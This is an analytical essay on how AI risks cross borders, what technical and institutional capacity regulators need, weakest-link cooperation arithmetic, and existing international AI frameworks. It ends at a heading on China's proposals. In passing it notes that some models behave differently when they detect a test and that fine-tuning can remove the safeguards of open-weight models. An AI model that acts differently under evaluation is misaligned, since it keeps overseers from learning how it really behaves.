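# International rules for transnational AI risks and the local technical capacity they depend on

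## How AI risks cross borders and what a state needs to act on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are machine systems that use their inputs to determine how to produce predictions, text, recommendations, decisions or actions. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so most governments have to deal with the effects of systems that foreign companies built under foreign law. A transnational AI risk is a possible harm from AI whose cause, spread or remedy involves more than one country. This includes cases where the user, the harm and the complaint are all in one country but the engineers who could correct the fault are in another.

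States have begun to write common frameworks for AI risks that cross borders. These are sets of AI rules, principles or procedures, binding or not, that several states have accepted. National authorities have to carry them out, and their means of doing so differ widely. In July 2026 the United Nations published the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the work of 40 experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity. The panel found that the skills needed to evaluate the most capable models are missing in most countries, many rich ones among them, and that most also depend on "systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

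A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. It can be as simple as a fixed list of questions with known answers or as elaborate as a simulated computer network for the model to attack. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training, are public. Otherwise, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and customers reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, sorts 95 notable models of 2025 by type of release. API access was the most common, with 45 models, followed by unrestricted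 open weights.

Oversight of a model depends a good deal on how it is released. According to the panel, outsiders have no control over a proprietary model and a medium degree of control over an open-weight one. Developers have the most power to prevent misuse when a model is proprietary, though the panel judges even that insufficient, and almost none once the weights are public.

### Three routes across a border

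Harm from AI can reach a country because people there use a model from another country, because an attack or failure spreads across borders, or because competition between states weakens the rules.

Use at a distance is the most ordinary of these. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and the panel reports that machine translation into the language has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". When a patient relies on a foreign translation service, its developer may have few Tigrinya readers on staff and never hear of the mistake. The developer of an online service can correct a mistake for all users at once, but copies of an open-weight model sit on machines that the developer cannot see, and no one can recall them. Users can also fine-tune such a model, i.e. train it further on their own examples,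 which can weaken or remove its safeguards. Even intact safeguards work less well in languages with little training data, and a developer focused on English-language fraud may not foresee a scam that runs through East African mobile-money platforms.

Attacks and failures cross borders because so many countries run the same software. In April 2026, frontier developers, together with large technology and financial institutions, began using new models to look for security flaws in widely used programs. Within a few weeks, according to the panel, the models had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine with two malformed packets. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing framework used worldwide, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Defenders made these discoveries,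 so they show what an attacker could do, not that an attack took place. But attackers could use the same ability, and they need not be in the country whose bank or hospital runs the flawed program. The developers limited access to a select group of partners, so a state outside that group has to wait for the patch. An actual intrusion occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for developers in many countries. Failures can also spread without an attacker. If a provider serves forty countries from one model, a faulty update reaches all forty at once.

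Competition affects AI systems only through its effect on the rules that govern them. A government that fears losing investment may relax a requirement or never adopt it. A company that dislikes a requirement may move its headquarters, staff or data centre to a country without one and keep serving its existing customers online. People in third countries then use models from the country with laxer rules, whatever their own parliaments have decided. The panel warns of a race to the bottom among both companies and countries, and suggests that shared standards could help avoid it. The European Union's representative gave a similar warning at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

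The United States is the most prominent example of relaxation. Stanford HAI records a shift toward deregulation in federal policy, even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills. The federal shift is limited evidence of a race because it does not show that foreign competition was the reason, and the state bills point in the opposite direction. Competition is probably the hardest to document of the ways AI risk crosses borders, although it may be the easiest to describe.

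### The parts of capacity

To act on any of these risks, a state needs technical capacity: the skilled staff, computing power, model access, data and tools to examine and oversee AI. Most countries first need data in their own languages, because developers already test in English. A state also needs institutional capacity, meaning the legal powers, budget, independence and coordination that let a public body use its technical capacity. The panel instead divides the field into infrastructure, talent, and a third heading that combines governance with public service. That division suits a development plan. For oversight, it helps to separate the parts of the third heading, because a regulator with excellent lawyers can still lack money, or be well funded but barred by a minister from publishing.

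Shortages are widespread, even in wealthy countries. The panel cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. The number is growing, and Stanford HAI notes particular momentum among lower-income economies, although a country with a strategy may not have the staff to carry it out. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to follow the technology and adapt their rules to it.

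### One regulator and one foreign chatbot

A hypothetical case shows how the parts depend on one another. Suppose that doctors in a mid-sized country complain to the medicines regulator that a popular chatbot gives wrong doses when patients ask in the national language. A foreign company runs the chatbot from servers abroad and has no office in the country. The subject is plausible, since by one estimate that the panel cites, one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness.

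The regulator needs legal powers to make the company hand over its safety tests. If the medicines law covers only firms with an establishment in the country, the company may decline, and the regulator can then examine only what any member of the public can see on the screen. Even where the law compels some disclosure, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, as the panel observes.

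If the company cooperates, the regulator still needs a suitable form of access to the model. With an ordinary account, officials can type questions and record the answers, which may be enough to find wrong doses. They cannot learn this way why the errors occur, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, which some models can do. Some methods for checking a model's honesty use its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. An outside examiner can apply these methods to a closed model only if the developer grants deeper access. The regulator also needs to know which version it is testing, because the company may replace the model during testing.

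Whoever designs the evaluation must then decide how many questions to ask, how often to repeat each one, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and which errors are dangerous rather than merely clumsy. Without staff who can make these decisions, a regulator may have only a set of screenshots that the company's specialists could easily dismiss. Staff also need questions and reference answers in the national language. Translating an English test by machine would risk introducing the kind of error that Tigrinya speakers have encountered. It is better to write the test with native speakers, an approach that the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes as a way for countries to assess systems in their own languages and contexts.

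Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the public debate might suggest, because when officials query a chatbot over the internet, the company's machines run the model. The regulator needs substantial computing power, owned or rented, mainly if it wants to run a large open-weight model or automate many thousands of test conversations. If it rents, the main constraint is budget, and the funding has to continue because a test from March is weak evidence about the model that patients use in September.

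The remaining parts matter once there is a test result. A regulator that answers to the health minister may find it hard to publish the result if the ministry has just bought the same chatbot for its clinics, and the test then changes nothing. A medicines regulator can usually judge a dose but cannot order a change to foreign software. That power may lie with the data-protection authority, the consumer agency, or only a regulator in the company's home country. Without coordination, each can reasonably believe that another is responsible.

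A state can work around some gaps in its capacity. Hired experts can stand in for permanent staff for a while, and a neighbour with the same language may share its test questions. Legal powers and independence have no such substitutes, because even with foreign help an agency cannot issue an order that its own law does not allow.

### Where the technical means are

The means of building AI are concentrated in very few places. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of AI chips working together at one site), China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35 and institutions in all other countries produced 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models.

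Both sets of numbers need to be read with care. The computing shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), whose data run to March 2025, well over a year before the panel's publication. The performance of leading systems was doubling every nine months. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because information about Chinese installations is scarce.

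A more recent estimate that uses a different method gives similar figures. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses customs records and domestic production data to follow the chips. It finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share remains the less certain figure, because Epoch's median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 would amount to roughly a third of the country's total computing power, and the range around that estimate is wide.

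The discrepancy is clearer in the model counts. The panel cites the AI Index for its numbers, but the numbers Stanford HAI printed there are lower and come from a snapshot of 12 February 2026. Curators keep adding models to the underlying database, so a later snapshot may explain the difference. The database doesn't cover every model, because the curators select for technical advance, historical significance or citations. A useful model for detecting crop disease in one province, for example, would probably not appear.

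| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI computing power by final location, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Notable models, 2025 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Notable models, 2025, selected places (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each |

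The two leading countries are far ahead on either count, and even fairly large errors in the data wouldn't change that. But the location of these machines is an imperfect guide to who uses them, since customers can reach many of them remotely through cloud services, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Ownership may be more useful for a regulator to know. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A ministry that rents computing power to test a foreign model may well rent it from the model's developer or one of the developer's investors.

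These figures describe who can build frontier models, but testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A state with a tiny share of the world's chips could still run a serious evaluation if it had skilled people, access to the model and suitable test questions. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 brief, the UN panel said countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or develop their own, and that good results depend on data, skills, workflows and institutions as well as suitable computing power. That is encouraging for a country that wants to benefit from AI, but it helps less with oversight. A country may successfully adapt a modest model for its farmers while its citizens take medical advice from a foreign chatbot that no one there has tested.

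Governments seem to be aware of the problem. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Brookings; most other groups put safety first. The two priorities are connected, because a state that cannot examine a model cannot tell whether its developer has followed a safety rule. Most states cannot inspect the AI systems they use, so whether a common rule can work depends largely on who has to do the technical work. Requiring developers to publish their test results demands little of an importing country beyond someone who can read them critically, whereas requiring every state to assess models before release would demand nearly all the parts of capacity at once.

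## When one country's weakness puts the others at risk

When a state cannot do its share of the technical work, the harm to other states depends on how national efforts combine. Economists have studied this problem for public goods, benefits that no one can withhold from others and that do not run out as more people use them. Protection from a dangerous AI system can be a public good. If a developer makes its model refuse to help with cyberattacks, people in countries that paid nothing for the work are safer too.

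Economists traditionally took the amount of a public good to be the sum of what each member of a community provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. If xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount that everyone receives, the rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

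Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), applied the same division to states, calling the three cases aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. His earlier chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives examples. Cutting greenhouse gases is an aggregate effort, because a tonne cut in any country counts the same. The polio vaccines came from a single best effort by researchers in the United States, who developed them for American needs, and the whole world now uses them. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link task, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. By extension, a weakest-link risk is one that a group contains only as well as its least protected member does.

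The temptation to leave the effort to others also depends on how contributions combine. Hirshleifer showed that communities undersupply a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and more under the best-shot rule. This is because nobody can make up for a neighbour's weak link, but when only the best shot counts, everyone can wait for somebody else to take it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong experimental support for these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

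If a state has good reason to do its part and still fails, it may lack the capacity. In the case of smallpox, according to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter, coordination should have been enough to eradicate the disease, since each country stood to gain from eliminating it once the others had, but some poor countries lacked the means. Foreign assistance of about $98 million helped them. The World Health Assembly voted to oblige members to pay about a third of it, and the rest came from bilateral aid and voluntary contributions, which Barrett calls miserly. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth $45 billion, or 459 times the assistance, though this ratio leaves out what the poor countries spent themselves.

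Countries can lack the will to act, too. Barrett also treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, but expects countries to spend too little on prevention because each gets only a fraction of the global benefit and cannot count on the others to stop an attack. They spend more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

### Ten states, with numbers

For many security tasks it is more natural to ask whether a state succeeds at all than how much it contributes. Let state i succeed with probability pᵢ, and suppose for now that the results are independent, so that knowing one does not help to predict another. If all n states must succeed, the probability of common success is the product of their separate probabilities:

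P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If one success is enough, the group fails only when every state fails, so:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If ten states each independently succeed with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is rather poor given how reliable each state is. If one state drops to 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.32. Raising the other nine to 0.99 would bring it back only to 0.46, and even nine perfect states could not lift it above 0.5. Restoring the weak state to 0.95 would recover the whole loss, which is the basic argument for spending money on another country's regulator.

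The risk of failure also grows with the number of countries that must succeed. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations succeeded with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 20,000. For that chance to reach even 0.60, each would need a probability of about 0.997. A rule that works only if every country carries it out is therefore fragile however much aid accompanies it, and its drafters would do well to reduce the number of states that have to succeed.

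When only one state needs to succeed, a group can be likely to succeed even if each state will probably fail. If ten states each succeed independently with probability 0.2, the probability that all of them fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.89. If one of the ten stops trying, that probability falls only to 0.87. When the outcome depends on the sum of all states' efforts, one weak state does limited damage. If ten states each succeed with probability 0.95, the expected number of successes is 9.5, and it falls to 9.05 if one state's probability drops to 0.5.

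### When failures are connected

States often don't succeed or fail independently. They may use the same test, hire the same contractor or wait for the same patch, and then they tend to fail together. In the extreme case, all ten states succeed or all ten fail. If each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is then 95%, compared with 60% if they were independent. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20%, compared with 89%. Shared tools therefore help when every state must succeed, provided the tools are good, but hurt when one success is enough. States searching a model for an unknown flaw would do better to use different methods.

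Criminals also make states' results depend on one another, because they can choose where to operate. Imagine that they make 100 attempts to set up an illegal AI service across ten states. Nine of the states each stop 95% of the attempts on their territory, and the tenth stops half. If the attempts are spread evenly, about 9.5 get through on average, 4.5 in the nine stronger states and 5 in the tenth. If the criminals all go to the tenth state, 50 get through, even though no state has become worse at stopping them. Better policing in the other nine then makes no difference, because no one is trying there. Even if only half the attempts move and the rest stay evenly spread, about 30 get through. As more criminals move, the number of successful attempts depends less on the average level of protection and more on the level in the weakest state.

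The argument depends on criminals knowing which state is weakest and being able to operate from it. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes a similar pattern in pollution, where emissions limits in some countries raise their industries' costs and polluting production shifts elsewhere. For AI, relocation is mainly inferred from incentives, though the inference is plausible because renting a server abroad costs little. But criminals also want fast connections, working payment systems and officials whose behaviour they can predict, and the country with the weakest regulator may not offer them.

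### Which AI tasks depend on everyone

The work of controlling AI does not follow a single rule. How much a weak state matters to the others varies from task to task:

| Task | How national efforts combine | Whose success is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before a frontier model's release | Weakest link in a short chain | The few leading developers and their home states |
| A shared evaluation method | Single best effort to create it, coordination to adopt it | One capable group, then many users |
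| Action against hosts of altered open-weight models | Weakest link in a long chain | Every state where a host could operate |
| Containing an incident | Depends on where the system runs | The provider's home state, or every state with affected machines |
| Protecting local users | Efforts mostly do not combine | Each state for itself |

Safeguards before release protect people only as well as those of the least careful leading developer, because a person whom one model refuses can try a rival. They are therefore not a single best effort, even though a safeguard in a closed model protects people wherever the model is used. But only a few home states have to succeed. If two each independently ensured adequate safeguards with probability 0.95, both would do so with probability 0.90.

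The problem with developing a shared evaluation method is who pays for it. If the country that gains most from a test would gain more than the test costs to develop, it has reason to develop the test alone, and others can use it. If only the combined benefit to all countries exceeds the cost, they have to share it. The polio vaccines were worth developing for one country alone, but vaccines for diseases that rich countries do not suffer from often are not. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks in English is probably worth developing alone too, but a test of medical advice in Tigrinya probably is not, at least for any country with a large AI budget. Once a test exists, states gain by using the same one because they can then compare results, much as pilots and air traffic controllers gain from a common language. Barrett warns, citing the QWERTY keyboard, that a poor standard can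 persist simply because everyone already uses it.

Altered open-weight models are the clearest weakest-link case. Someone can remove a model's safeguards, put the altered copy on a server and offer it to customers anywhere. Customers need only one host, so the effort to stop them fails if any one state fails. In the example of ten states that each have a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.60, which leaves a 0.40 chance that at least one host survives. Even if every state succeeded, a person with suitable hardware could still run a private copy without a host. Action against hosts makes misuse less convenient and more expensive, which may deter a casual fraudster more than a well-funded group.

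Incidents are harder to classify. If a fault sits in a closed model, the provider can shut the model down for every country at once, so the response depends on whether the provider's home state can make it do so. If malicious software is spreading between machines, any country that leaves its machines infected can reinfect the others. Secrecy can do as much harm as technical weakness. According to Barrett, Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) secret, and other countries lost the chance to defend themselves.

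A regulator that fails to protect local users mostly harms its own public. It may also harm other countries if nobody there reports a fault that affects them too, but the main reason to build capacity in this case is the state's duty to its own people. Foreign donors who respond only to threats to themselves would not fund this work.

### The judgement of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how severe 24 AI risks are and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts judged severity and responsibility only for risks in their own fields. They rated severity by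 distributing 100 points among five levels of harm over five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

The experts placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Both groups received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 for most risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI but may not use it received 2 to 3 for responsibility and 4 to 5 for vulnerability.

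Two of the 24 risks directly concern weak links. Competitive dynamics is a race among developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest reductions in the study. Governance failure is the failure of regulation and oversight to keep pace with AI. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14 to 17% across the two risks, which implies about 14% for governance failure. It is not among the five most severe risks, but Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, lists it among the experts' top priorities in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026).

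These percentages are best read as a measure of concern. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The 95% interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so a gap of two or three points between risks means little. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also points out that the risks overlap, so their percentages can't be added together.

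The study also provides less evidence about weak states than its subject suggests. Its definition of governance failure covers both a parliament that refuses to legislate and a regulator with no engineers. The responsibility score combines a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm, so a high score for governments does not mean the experts think governments are able to act. The panel also included few of the people most likely to know what an underfunded regulator can do. Of the 211 panellists whose region Saeri and colleagues list, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa.

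One of the study's arguments does apply to states. Developers under competitive pressure may lobby for weaker rules, which in turn make it harder for any developer to remain cautious. Saeri and colleagues warn that the two groups with the most responsibility could therefore weaken together. In the terms of the earlier calculation, their failures are connected, so a country that treats foreign developers and foreign regulators as two separate defences overestimates its protection.

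### Whether a few capable states are enough

One could argue that only the few countries that host frontier developers need serious technical capacity. They can examine a model before release, when a correction protects everyone, and they have legal power over the company. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and spreading them over 193 agencies would leave most with too few to be useful. The arithmetic of long chains also supports concentrating capacity. The Delphi study offers some support too. One participant called "upstream" actors the best point of intervention, and Saeri and colleagues reason that for the most severe harms, action by the businesses and people who use a model would come too late or be too small. However, they were comparing developers with users and did not ask how many governments need capacity.

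The world is well placed to manage the risks from closed models as long as the host states are willing to act. Because these models are concentrated in a few countries, the rest of the world has to rely on only a few states, but it has no substitute if one of them fails. The study's web summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, the world may still be at risk if others do not. A host state that is able to test a model may still decide not to for fear of losing a race, and more capacity would not change that decision.

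Open-weight models considerably weaken the few-states view. In late 2026 the best of them trail the strongest closed models by a matter of months. Safeguards on a closed model therefore delay the spread of a capability only briefly, though defenders can use that time to patch software or prepare hospitals and banks. A supporter of that view could answer that the leading open-weight models also come from a handful of countries, whose governments could require tests before the weights become public. Such tests would be worth having, but the safeguards would have to survive further training by people who want to remove them, and a single permissive state could allow the release of a model that nobody can recall. The countries where people host and use the copies would then have to manage the risk.

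A more basic difficulty is that the state hosting the developer may never see harms that arise in use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a US company's open model. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, the local firm is the more obvious party to hold liable, while the foreign developer's responsibility is unsettled. American testers could have found the original model reasonably safe before release and still missed the problem, because the firm may have retrained the model, connected it to an outdated list of medicines or offered it in a language they did not test. Only someone who examines the finished product where patients use it is likely to notice the problem.

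A few capable states can thus do much of the work on closed frontier models and create most of the difficult tests, but they cannot act against a server in another jurisdiction or check a chatbot in a language their staff do not speak. Every country needs some capacity of its own, though on a smaller scale than a frontier testing laboratory. This includes officials who can order a host to take down a model, engineers who can isolate an infected network, and people who can test products in the languages and services in which the public uses them.

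## What the existing international frameworks ask of states

Only one treaty on AI would oblige its members to give their oversight bodies the staff and powers they need, and it is not yet in force. Most other common frameworks are recommendations, voluntary codes or forums, which a government can ignore without breaking international law.

| Framework | Addressed to | Binding? | Domestic act it presupposes | Consequence of inaction |
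|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States and the EU, once they ratify | Yes, after entry into force | Laws or other measures, and an independent oversight body | Talks among the parties |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Adhering governments and those who develop or operate AI | No | Policies of the government's choice | No penalty |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Organisations that develop advanced AI | No | None | A gap in the public record |
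| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | All UNESCO members | No | Submission to national authorities, then reports | No penalty |
| Summit declarations (since 2023) | Governments that endorse them | No | Varies | No penalty |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | States that join | Yes, as a founding treaty | Ratification | The state remains outside |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | All UN members | No | None | Other countries shape the discussion |

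### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Non-member countries that helped negotiate the treaty may also join, and Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States have signed it.

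Most of the treaty's duties require governments to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a company or citizen would usually feel their effect through national law, and a state whose laws already achieve the result need not pass new ones. Each party must apply the treaty to AI that public authorities use, or that private firms use on their behalf. National defence is outside its scope, and a party may exempt activities that protect its national security. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion could cover frontier models, which a developer may keep in its own laboratory for months before release.

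Article 16, on risk and impact management, would create most of the technical work. If a public hospital buys a foreign model to translate between doctors and patients, the national rules that Article 16 requires mean that someone has to consider the context and intended use, judge how severe and probable the harms are, and, where appropriate, hear from the people whose rights are at stake. This work continues throughout the system's life, with monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, the rules must also require tests before first use and after every significant modification. If the developer updates its model every few months, the hospital could need several tests a year, although the state has considerable freedom to decide which changes are significant. The state must also assess whether any uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it doesn't have to impose one.

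Article 14 covers remedies, but only to the extent that a state's international obligations already require them, so it mainly adds means of using an existing right. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. A welfare office that rejects a claim based on a foreign model's output can explain its decision only if it has the supplier's documentation. The duty therefore depends on a purchasing contract or a law that requires the supplier to provide it.

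Amoroso points out in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that "oversight" in Article 8 of the convention means institutional supervision, such as independent audits or monitoring authorities, rather than a requirement that a person review each output. Article 26 obliges every party to establish or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and to ensure that this body is independent and has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". This is probably the most explicit demand for technical and institutional capacity in any international framework on AI.

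The treaty's oversight requirement is weak because it sets no minimum for staff, budget or access to models. A government could designate an existing ombudsman and declare the office's resources sufficient. The treaty also creates no fund for parties that can't afford the work, though it contains a general duty to cooperate and encourages parties to assist states that have not joined. Measures may vary with the severity and probability of harm, but the treaty makes no allowance for a country's means, so Moldova would owe the same oversight as the United Kingdom.

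A party that does little would face mild consequences. It must report on its activities within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that. The Conference of the Parties, the members' meeting, can discuss problems and make recommendations, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention has no court and no penalties, but courts elsewhere might still give it some force. A legal study of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the convention's principles can guide interpretation as human rights standards develop. A judge could then draw on them in a case brought under an older human rights treaty.

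### The choice on private companies

Under Article 3(1)(b) of the convention, each party must address the risks from private companies that do not act for a public authority. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed declarations by Norway, the EU and Ukraine. Norway promised to apply the obligations to private actors but named no law for doing so. The EU promised to apply them, through its AI Act, to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead but did not specify them.

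Norway's promise is the broadest, but it will be hard for outsiders to check until the government names the laws that fulfil it. The EU's promise is easier to check because the AI Act sets detailed duties and deadlines, but it has the same limits as the Act. A European company that sells a system only to customers in Africa appears to fall outside the declaration. Brookings reports that the EU has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Ukraine's wording could cover anything from strict licensing to guidance for industry, as long as the measures fit the treaty's purpose.

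Patients who receive wrong dosage advice from a foreign chatbot could expect documentation rules and a way to complain if their state has chosen to apply the full obligations. If it has chosen other measures, their protection depends on what the government later adopts. This flexibility probably helped win signatures, and it may suit a country that is at war or short of regulators. But two parties can comply and still give their publics very different protection against the same company.

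### Five ratifications

None of these duties applies yet, because the treaty enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have consented to be bound. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's list of 23 October has 21 signatories and no other ratifications, and no more appear to have ratified since.

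The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. Ratification by Canada, Japan, Uruguay and the United States would not be enough, because none of them is a member state. No EU country has signed in its own name. Unless one does, the three will have to come from the fifteen non-EU member states that have signed, which include Albania, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

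The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the last necessary ratification. If that ratification came on 15 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May 2027. Switzerland is one candidate to ratify, and participants at a Zurich conference in September 2026 discussed its path towards doing so, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The United States looks unlikely to ratify while its federal government prefers voluntary arrangements with developers.

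The Council of Europe calls the EU the treaty's first party. But in treaty law, "party" usually means a state or organisation for which the treaty is in force, so the two-year deadline for the EU's first report has probably not started. In the meantime, general treaty law requires signatories only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, so they have no duty to hire an inspector or open a complaints office.

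### Recommendations, codes and declarations

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five principles, including transparency, safety and accountability, are for everyone who develops or operates AI. Five recommendations to governments cover areas such as research, skills and international cooperation. A government that adheres to them makes a political commitment but chooses its own policies. The OECD can compare those policies but can't punish a member that has none.

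Voluntary texts can still shape binding ones. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the OECD principles among the documents the convention's negotiators took into account, and the convention defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. Within weeks of the OECD principles' adoption, the G20, a group of large economies, also adopted principles drawn from them. A country that had no part in the voluntary text may therefore find much of the vocabulary settled by the time it joins treaty talks.

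The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, asks developers to assess and reduce the risks of advanced AI systems, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and protect them against theft. Companies can answer a common set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes their answers. No state has to pass a law for this to work. A small regulator can read the answers for free, but it needs someone who can tell what a company has left out, and the code gives it no power to demand the missing information.

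The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026. Participants in a July Brookings dialogue said it now draws on additional sources of data. Yet G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at their June summit in Évian, even though they invited AI executives to a working lunch there. It is too early to call the framework abandoned, but a voluntary scheme depends more on political attention than a legal duty does.

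UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership of any of these standard-setters. All its member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* in 2021, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The recommendation covers fields from health to the environment and asks governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems. It also opposes using them for social scoring and mass surveillance. Under UNESCO's constitution, members must put a recommendation before their competent national authorities within a year and report on what they have done, but they don't have to follow it. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026, so the recommendation's influence there is uncertain.

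The AI summit declarations are looser still. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that they should work together on the risks. At Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies made their own safety commitments. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 and faced no legal consequence. India hosted the next summit in 2026, and Geneva will host one in 2027. The summits have had the most effect where governments used them to start domestic initiatives. The United Kingdom and the United States, for example, both announced AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models, around the time of Bletchley.

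### China's proposals

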